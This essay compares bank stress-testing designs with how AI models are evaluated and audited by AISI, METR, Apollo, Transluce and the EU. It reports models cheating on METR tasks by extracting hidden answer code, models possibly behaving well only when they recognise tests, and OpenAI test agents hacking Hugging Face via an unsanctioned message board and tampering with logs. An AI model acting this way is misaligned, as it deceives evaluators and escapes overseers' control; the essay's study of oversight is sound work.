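
### A harder network, solved at once

By the end of 2026, AISI had built Zero Energy, a much harder network than The Last Ones, with stronger security and no planted route through it. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The work took five months, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks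 UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the first try and finished all 12 runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 runs that weren't cut short by a technical fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI notes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

The test clearly separated the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol but could not rank the two Astra models by success rate. AISI could still compare their speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and used $168 of tokens, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

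At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000, so running the test is cheap and most of the effort goes into building it. If each new network takes months to build and a new model can solve it in a day, the institute will struggle to keep the test hard enough to be informative.

The result was partly due to a setup error, which Mathur describes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. This made the test easier, while limited elicitation would have made the models look weaker. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured, and says that a larger budget, better software or a human guide could improve the results. The published runs don't show how much harder the network would have been without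 the error.

AISI plans to correct the error and test two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. Scores on the corrected network won't be directly comparable with the December scores unless AISI runs the older models again.

The network was also small, and although it had automated protection, nobody was watching it for intruders. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

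### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270

The non-profit METR also runs its own tests, mostly on software tasks. It gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. It estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes METR's attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026.

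OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one without its usual guardrails, along with access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking the task's rules as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

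METR normally counts such an attempt as a failure. It also calculated the result in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

An invented example shows why the choice matters. A model tries ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so its 50% horizon must be shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is longer than the tasks, perhaps by a lot. Leaving out the four cheating attempts gives a rate of 67%, but this uses only six of the ten attempts.

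None of the three treatments measures what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. It might have solved some of those tasks honestly, in which case the 11.3-hour estimate is too low. Counting an answer obtained by cheating as a solution makes the estimate too high. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks its instructions and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

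METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So an independent test relied partly on the developer's own results for one of its main conclusions.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

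METR argues that a test before release can't establish whether a model has learned to hide bad behaviour from its developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Would two institutes get the same answer?

Ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If two of these bodies tested the same model and got different results, they would have to rule out differences in method before drawing conclusions about the model. For example, using METR's data for GPT-5.6 Sol, two institutes that scored every attempt the same way except those in which the model cheated could report results of 11 hours and 270 hours.

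They could also disagree because one set a lower token limit, used simpler software or received an earlier checkpoint. Sharing methods can remove some of these differences. In May 2026, AISI and Australia's institute agreed to work together on good evaluation practice and share research findings. In June, AISI announced it was releasing parts of its evaluation software for anyone to use. But if every institute used the same software, they would also share its flaws, so matching results would be weaker evidence.

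### Money and access

The American center, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the roughly $80 million that Britain's AISI gets, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

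The center has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It may still be testing models, but outsiders can't use its results or check its methods.

In October, the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics worry that political pressure could alter the center's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more money and attention.

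AISI has more money, but its access is uncertain. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not submit their new models. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. OpenAI evidently did not cut AISI off completely, since the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The three models in the published Zero Energy results all came from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other companies' models, but until it does, its hardest test bed can't be used to compare developers. On 1 December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was offering developers AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models, but developers are free to decline it.

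## Outside bodies that check AI developers' tests

A developer can also run the tests itself, write a report arguing that its model is safe enough, and let an outside body examine the evidence. The outside body does much the same job as the ECB when it reviews banks' submissions, except that the developer usually decides whether to have a review and who carries it out.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this work auditing. A third party with deep access to non-public information verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, and judges its practices against standards. They propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such reviews, so they have both experience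 of the field and an interest in its growth.

### What there is to check

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 17 hacking tests. The developer might have run 20 and left out the three the model passed, so a reviewer needs the full list. The reviewer also has to check whether the tests cover the attacks that matter, and whether the model had enough tokens and good enough tools to show what it could do.

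Transcripts, the records of everything a model wrote and did during a test, can reveal problems that don't show up in a score. A model may have failed because a tool broke, or behaved well because it noticed that it was being tested. The scoring can also be wrong, especially if another AI model did it. If a model fails 20 tests that all involve the same kind of attack, the developer cannot conclude that it is harmless, even if it wasn't failing on purpose.

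### METR's review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote its first report on sabotage risk, a pilot, in 2025, and METR published a review of it in October. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, concluding that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

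METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports that the reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. They also asked more than two dozen questions, which Anthropic answered in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document.

Anthropic said that four of the five redactions protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR thought that one of the four was really about commercially sensitive information, and that part of one passage could be made public with little harm. But it judged that none of the five redacted passages would have greatly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

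METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major objections to the reasoning. One concerned Anthropic's tests for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. These tests relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and a model may behave well in them only because it recognises that it is being tested. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had checked the two models differently.

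A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can spot the tests. Suppose that, before any tests, there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals. If the tests would expose such a model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If the model can spot the tests, so that they would expose it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4%.

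The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence on the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The company relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff.

After seeing a draft of METR's review, Anthropic revised its report, and METR reviewed it again.

| Anthropic's claim, shortened | METR on the February version | METR on the March version |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
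| The tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Its limits and Anthropic's safeguards make ambitious harm very difficult | Agree | Agree |
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Agree | Agree |

METR dropped two of its significant issues and six minor ones, but it still had both major objections in March. This is not surprising, because Anthropic could rewrite an argument in a week but not run new experiments on whether models recognise tests.

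The review also relied in places on Anthropic's own statements. METR wanted to know whether the model's written reasoning mentioned cheating when it cheated on certain impossible tasks, which the transcripts would show. Anthropic replied that it generally did, and METR dropped the issue. Anthropic also told METR that its own experiments on whether the model could secretly carry out a side task had flaws, and that the model was probably less capable at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments might contain errors nobody had caught.

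METR agreed partly because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and says it would otherwise have been less confident. Anthropic's report could not have included this evidence, and a reviewer who had to decide before the release would not have had it either.

Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of the review. It asked for one change, to a passage about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, which weakened the veto because people would have noticed if no review appeared.

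### One missing answer in a survey of 16

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also discusses the staff survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools, and used their answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research.

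The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 1% or 45%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, which may have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

Five Anthropic employees at first gave a more worrying answer in a survey. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR accepted that all five had changed their minds. For the later review, METR received more material on the survey, and Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have said that 15 answers were below 50% and one was missing.

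One answer out of 16 doesn't change much, but a reader of the published report could not have found the error. METR missed it until it had more access to the process, and even then it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. In effect, METR used its own measurements as a challenger model. An auditor that could not test models would have had to disagree or take Anthropic's conclusion on trust.

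### Six days at OpenAI

A reviewer can also check a developer's records of an incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. On 26 August, OpenAI and independent firms published separate findings (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

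For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises examining how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Redwood Research says the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood scientist on the team, says that OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt says about 1,200 agents were on the message board that week.

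Three people could hardly have read the full records of 1,200 agents in six days. The records may also have needed checking, since the agents had tried to tamper with logs. The report states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. That covers what OpenAI removed from the text, but not material the investigators never had time to look for.

METR later called for independent investigators to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants these investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Without that access, investigators can describe what agents did but will struggle to establish what in their training led to it.

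### What the law requires

METR needed the company's consent in all of these cases, but the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that do not depend on consent.

The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this. Signatories agree to document their evaluations in a report to the Commission's AI Office, and to have independent outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. The main exceptions to outside testing are when the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, and when the signatory searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator.

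Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the model, including the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

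This sequence resembles the ECB's "comply or explain", except that the ECB has its own figure from the first round. If the Commission starts testing only after it finds the documents inadequate, it will have nothing to compare them with unless it develops its own tests in the meantime.

The Illinois law SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Models change much more often than once a year. Outsiders published tests of three new OpenAI models between June and December 2026 alone. A yearly audit could still examine things that change more slowly, such as how a company monitors its models and who can stop a release.

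### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Embedding outside evaluators within AI developers is meant to address a weakness in tests of finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Developers also use models internally long before release, and the danger depends on both the model and the developer's procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use. METR, working from outside, had already found that Anthropic monitored only about 10% of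 the use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and recommended raising this to nearly 100%.

Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that METR had begun work. According to a Reuters report that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public.

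OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November.

| Evaluator | Developer | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | No veto, narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
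| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitoring | Reports to come |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's work comes closest to checking a developer's tests in the strict sense. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on OpenAI's premises, of how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to earn training rewards by cheating.

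OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research are narrower than Anthropic's for METR. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months with limited access. OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable.

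Apollo may explain publicly how all this limits its work, including when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an independent assessment.

Restrictions on what employees can tell outside evaluators matter because employees often know which test results a report left out. By October, OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, colleagues who heard about the firings would probably be more careful about what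 they told an evaluator.

### Who chooses the tests and the reviewer

The main objection to all these arrangements is that the developer chooses the tests, picks the reviewer and decides what the reviewer may see. It could design tests that its model is likely to pass, and could hire a reviewer who asks few questions.

Developers and some evaluators reply that nobody else has the access, computing power and experience with the model to test it properly. This is a good argument for letting the developer run most of the tests. METR's experience with the survey also shows how much a reviewer can miss without access to internal records.

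But the reply does not justify letting the developer choose what to test. At OpenAI, METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access, and can run its own experiments on versions of the model saved during training. An outsider can therefore decide what to test while using the developer's models and computers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead has evaluators start from the developer's own safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. That gives a reviewer a clear task, but a risk that the developer makes no claim about could go unexamined.

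The reply is weaker still on the choice of reviewer, since another body could choose one without losing any of the developer's knowledge. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in appointing the company's board, is a candidate for this role. The trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

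The choice of evaluator matters more when the evaluator has financial ties to the developer. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they evaluate. But it directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture clearly would not meet that standard. BlackRock was kept out of Spain's 2012 bank test over a similar conflict of interest.

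A reviewer chosen by the developer won't necessarily be lenient. METR published the finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, even though Anthropic could have blocked publication. But METR is only one reviewer, and it cares a great deal about its reputation for independence. A developer that wanted an easier review could choose a different reviewer.

Even a fully independent reviewer needs enough staff. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that supervisors station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison counts against the company, since banks get whole teams of examiners and METR has six people. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six people can still find serious problems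 if they choose well what to examine, but they can't give much assurance about the parts of the company they never reached.

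## What the cases share and where they differ

In nearly every bank stress test, public authorities write the scenario and act on the result, whoever runs the models. An exception is the ECB's 2026 reverse stress test, for which each bank wrote its own scenario. In each of the AI cases, the developer does at least one of those two jobs.

| Case | Writes the scenario or tasks | Supplies data or access | Runs the models or tests | Checks | Acts on the result |
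|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve | Banks | Federal Reserve | Its validation unit and, since 2025, public comment | Federal Reserve, by formula |
| IMF, euro area 2025 | IMF staff | European supervisors | IMF staff | IMF staff | European authorities, if they accept the advice |
| Spain, September 2012 | Committee of public bodies | Banco de España, banks and auditors | Oliver Wyman | Committee of public bodies | Spanish government |
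| European Banking Authority | European Systemic Risk Board and ECB | Banks | Banks, with some parameters from the authorities | ECB and national supervisors | The same supervisors, by judgement |
| Bank of England, full test | Bank of England | Banks | Banks and Bank of England | Bank of England | Bank of England, by judgement |
| Swiss National Bank | Swiss National Bank | Banks | Swiss National Bank | Swiss National Bank | FINMA, the supervisor |
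| FINMA | FINMA | The global banks | The global banks | FINMA, with the central bank's results | FINMA |
| Bank of Japan | Bank of Japan | Banks | Bank of Japan | Bank of Japan | Nobody automatically; the central bank talks to banks |
| AISI and its US counterpart | The institute | Developers, by consent | The institute | The institute | The developer |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | OpenAI | METR | METR | OpenAI |
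| Report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI |
| EU AI Act | Developer, under a code of practice | Developer | Developer and outside evaluators | European Commission | European Commission, with fines |

Banking and AI differ more in the last column than in the column for who runs the tests. A bank that disputes its result is still subject to the capital requirement or guidance that follows, whereas a developer outside the EU that disputes an evaluator's finding can usually release the model anyway.

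### Cost

Banks pay for the modelling when they run the models, and the supervisor pays for the checking. If the supervisor runs the models, it pays for the modelling, but banks still pay to produce the data. The online annex to the 2018 comparison by Baudino and colleagues gives a rough count of the authorities' staff.

| Test in 2018 | Who ran the models | Authority's staff | Banks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
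| ECB, test of individual banks | Banks | More than 300, for quality assurance | About 100 |
| ECB, top-down test | ECB | 5 to 10 | About 100 |
| Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve | More than 40 at the Board, plus others across the system | 35 |
| Japan's Financial Services Agency | Banks | 6, plus the teams that supervise each bank | 7 |
| Bank of Japan | Bank of Japan | About 5 | About 370 |
| Swiss National Bank | Swiss National Bank | About 3 full-time posts | About 95 |
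| FINMA | Banks | About 1 full-time post | 2 |

The ECB needed at least 30 times as many people to check the banks' results as to produce its own. The gap with Switzerland is even wider. The Swiss National Bank ran about five adverse scenarios on about 95 banks, producing roughly 475 results, or about 160 per full-time post. The test that banks ran for the ECB had one adverse scenario and about 100 banks, with three reviewers for each result.

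These ratios don't measure efficiency, because the results differ so much in depth. The ECB's reviewers were checking detailed figures that the authorities would publish bank by bank, while the Swiss National Bank published no figures at all. FINMA's test was bank-run and took one post, while the Federal Reserve ran its own models and needed more than 40 people. Who runs the models explains only part of that difference, because staffing also depends on the number of banks and on how the authority uses the results. The Federal Reserve's figures are public and could already lead to limits on a bank's dividends in 2018, so they had to withstand closer scrutiny than the Bank of Japan's published totals.

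The Basel Committee warns that staff numbers are hard to compare because many authorities borrow people from other departments during a test. Its 2017 report gives a figure of more than 250 full-time equivalent staff for the EU-wide exercise. That figure and the ECB's 300 come from different years and count different things, but they are of the same order of magnitude.

Banks' costs can be much larger. One global bank in the Committee's survey had 550 people working only on the regulatory stress test, and more than 2,000 contributed at the peak. The Committee also found some evidence that banks employ more people on stress testing where the authorities publish the results, so publication may add to a bank's costs even if the supervisor runs the models. The available staff counts don't cover both the supervisor and the banks for the same test, so it is impossible to say how much switching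 designs would save in total.

In the Committee's survey, about four in ten authorities used one adverse scenario, three in ten used two, and three in ten used more.

### Expertise

To build a loss model, a supervisor has to work out what drives a bank's losses and which of the bank's data it can trust. The Swiss National Bank began with the data. After its experience with an IMF assessment, it created a detailed standard database on the two global banks in 2008 so that it could benchmark their stress tests and run its own independently. It began regular tests with several scenarios in 2012. FINMA could probably manage with a single post partly because the central bank already had its own estimates for the same two banks.

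This kind of skill is expensive. In the Basel Committee's survey, 82% of authorities named resources as one of their three greatest obstacles, compared with 43% for validating results and models and 32% for data availability. The most common specialists on the larger teams were modellers and risk experts, who are often in short supply. Only about a tenth of authorities used outside consultants, usually in small numbers, so Spain's decision to hand its loss models to Oliver Wyman was unusual.

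Banks should learn about their own risks by running the models, and the Committee's survey suggests that most try to. About three-quarters of banks said the main purpose of stress testing was to assess their own capital. But nearly a fifth ranked regulatory compliance as the first or second purpose, which the Committee calls disappointing. In about half the banks, the business lines helped to write scenarios or review results. In the others, the people who make the loans were little involved, so they probably learned little from the exercise.

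FINMA gives banks an unusual incentive to improve their models. If it doubts a bank's modelling, it explains why and adds a specific amount to the bank's projected losses until the bank improves its approach. For example, if FINMA thought the invented bank's losses should be 5.76 instead of 3.78, it would add 1.98 and leave the bank's own figure visible beside the correction. The ECB would ask the bank to change its submission, after which the bank's figure and the supervisor's would look the same. Under the Federal Reserve's test, a better in-house model would not affect the bank's buffer.

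The addition does give the bank a financial reason to work on its model, but the bank only has to convince FINMA, and it might do that with a model that is still wrong. The benefit can also fade. Baudino and colleagues warn that if a test changes too little from one round to the next, banks may get used to it and authorities may learn less from it.

### Comparability

Two banks with identical loans may report different losses because they used different scenarios, different rules or different models. Authorities can standardise each of these separately.

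| What the banks share | Example | What can still separate two identical banks |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | FINMA | Assumptions about costs and recoveries, and the banks' loan-loss models |
| Scenario and method | European Banking Authority | The banks' loan-loss models |
| Scenario, method and model | Federal Reserve | Errors in the data |

For the invented bank, the EBA's four rules closed about 60% of the gap between the bank's own result and the supervisor's, and the supervisor's loan-loss model closed the rest. The split could be very different in a real test, but a shared scenario alone leaves a lot of room for results to differ.

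Most authorities are much less prescriptive than the EBA. More than half of those in the Basel Committee's survey gave banks mainly high-level guidance for bank-run tests. Others wrote prescriptive instructions, and very few left the method entirely to the banks.

Using the same model for every bank makes the results comparable but not necessarily accurate, because the model may miss real differences between banks, such as how they treat borrowers who pay late.

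Stress test results also usually cannot be compared across countries. British and American banks' results, for example, come from different scenarios, methods and models. Baudino and colleagues suggest that authorities agree on a few global scenarios for large international banks, which each authority would run through its own models alongside its local scenarios. This would remove one source of difference. The Basel Committee found that fewer than one authority in five thought it common to exchange stress test plans and results with foreign supervisors of the same bank.

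*Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* argues that tests should be simultaneous as well as consistent, so that an authority can see risks across the whole system. Results from the same model run a year apart may differ because the economy has changed.

### Firm-specific detail

A bank's departure from the average is information if it rests on evidence that the bank did not choose for the test, such as a contract, a default record or an auditor's sample of loan files. It is closer to discretion if the bank can point only to its own forecast. For example, the Federal Reserve's card model allows for contracts under which a partner shares the losses, and an examiner can read those contracts. An examiner has no comparable document to check when a bank says it will cut costs in a recession.

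True information can still bias a result if the bank reports only the part that helps it. Suppose a bank has ten unusual features, five that each lower its expected losses by 0.2 and five that each raise them by 0.2. The correct adjustment is zero. If the bank documents only the five favourable features, its projected losses fall by 1.0, even though every document is accurate. Morgan Stanley's challenge to the Federal Reserve raised the same worry. A supervisor can look for the unfavourable features itself, which takes detailed data and time. Or it can allow only adjustments that make a result worse, as Oliver Wyman did with the Spanish banks' business plans. The second approach takes little work, but it penalises a bank whose advantages are real.

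A change in a bank's model is more suspicious when it coincides with a harsher scenario, because a real feature of the bank's customers should show up in quiet years too. Niepmann and Stebunovs found that model changes coincided with harsher scenarios between the 2014 and 2016 European tests.

Large banks have the same problem internally. Among the very largest banks in the Basel Committee's survey, roughly half had a central team do the stress test analysis, and the rest left it to the business lines. The Committee says a central team makes the work consistent but may lose touch with the people who know the portfolios. So a bank's own model may already lack some of the local detail that is supposed to justify using it. One international bank sends out written instructions from its centre, has local teams run the tests, and challenges their results before adding them up, which is very close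 to a constrained bottom-up test.

### How the designs map onto AI

AISI's tests resemble a top-down test because the institute runs one method on every company's models. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports resemble a bottom-up test with quality assurance.

METR's own measurements of Claude Opus 4.6 served as a challenger model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, recommends that regulators do this deliberately, by collecting their own private evaluations over the years and using them to test whether companies' experiments are reliable.

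A loss model and a hacking test for AI models both cost a lot to build and little to run, but the loss model stays useful for longer. The link between unemployment and mortgage defaults changes slowly, so a central bank can re-estimate last year's model with new data. By contrast, the Astra models solved AISI's hardest network in its first published tests.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first use of embedded evaluators, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. This is good evidence that inside access is useful, but one person working for three weeks is a far smaller effort than the ECB's, which has three reviewers for each bank.

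Several AI institutes have worked together on shared tasks in joint exercises aimed at comparability. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) records what each institute did. In one exercise, Singapore and Japan led the multilingual part, Britain led the cybersecurity part, and all three ran tests. The EU's AI Office joined the discussions and helped with analysis, but the paper found no record that it ran any tests. In another exercise, the AI Office ran cybersecurity evaluations itself.

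By running a test, an institute learns where the software breaks and how much the settings affect the score, just as a supervisor learns from building a loss model. The institutes' exercises can also show how much the tester affects the result. But they provide little evidence of how developers' own results compare, because the institutes ran the tests.

### The missing design: common tests that developers run

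In the EBA's stress test, banks run the models, but an authority sets the scenario, the rules and the templates. No AI testing regime yet works this way. Public benchmarks come closest in form because they have common tasks and scoring, and developers often run them on their own models. But developers can choose which benchmarks to report and how much computing power to use. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to evaluate and document their models but does not set a common list of tasks.

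| Element | European Banking Authority's test | What AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Common task | One adverse scenario | A task set written by an authority, with part of it unpublished |
| Common settings | Caps, floors and prescribed formulas | Minimum numbers of tokens and attempts, a stated model version, and a rule on safeguards |
| Common scoring | CET1 ratio after three years | One definition of success, including how to treat cheating |
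| Submission | Templates in three rounds | Results and transcripts of every run |
| Check | Quality assurance and challenger models | An institute that reruns a sample |
| Consequence | Pillar 2 guidance | A response agreed before the test |

The EBA's caps and floors block assumptions that would make a bank's results look too good, and the settings for AI tests would have to do the same for developers. In a test of dangerous abilities, a low score makes the developer look good, so the rules should set a minimum effort. A developer could use more tokens than the minimum, but not fewer. In a test of how well a model's safeguards resist attack, the rules would have to require a minimum effort by the attacker.

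Checking a developer's results might be much easier than checking a bank's. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 40 of 200 hacking tasks, or 20%, and the institute reruns 40 tasks chosen at random, with the same settings. If the model solves 10, that is no cause for concern, because a model with a true rate of 20% would solve 10 or more about 27% of the time. If it solves 14, the institute should ask questions, because a model with that true rate would solve 14 or more only about 2% of the time. At $168 each, the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest network, 40 reruns would cost less than $7,000.

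The main difficulty is keeping the tests secret. A developer has to see the tests to run them, and could then train its next model on them, deliberately or not. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do too little to protect evaluators' tests and developers' models, and examines cryptography and specialised hardware as ways to protect both.

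*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) considers benchmark tasks for approving AI in finance and predicts that firms will optimise for them. It compares this with capital rules before 2008, when banks that later failed reported capital that gave no sign of trouble. The paper suggests keeping the design of the tasks somewhat ambiguous. That would make training to the test harder, but common settings and scoring work best when everyone knows them. An authority could publish the rules and a set of practice tasks, and keep the scored tasks private for an institute to run.

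A constrained test would also need someone to require it. If participation were voluntary, developers with the most worrying models could stay out.

### Where the parallel fails

Banking supervisors have an agreed measure, the CET1 ratio, and most of the design questions are about how to project it. The ratio combines losses on mortgages, bonds and frauds in one number, and a bank that is two points short can fix the shortfall by raising capital or paying out less. An AI evaluation might find that a model is good at hacking, poor at chemistry and sometimes deceptive, but there is no accepted way to combine these findings into one measure.

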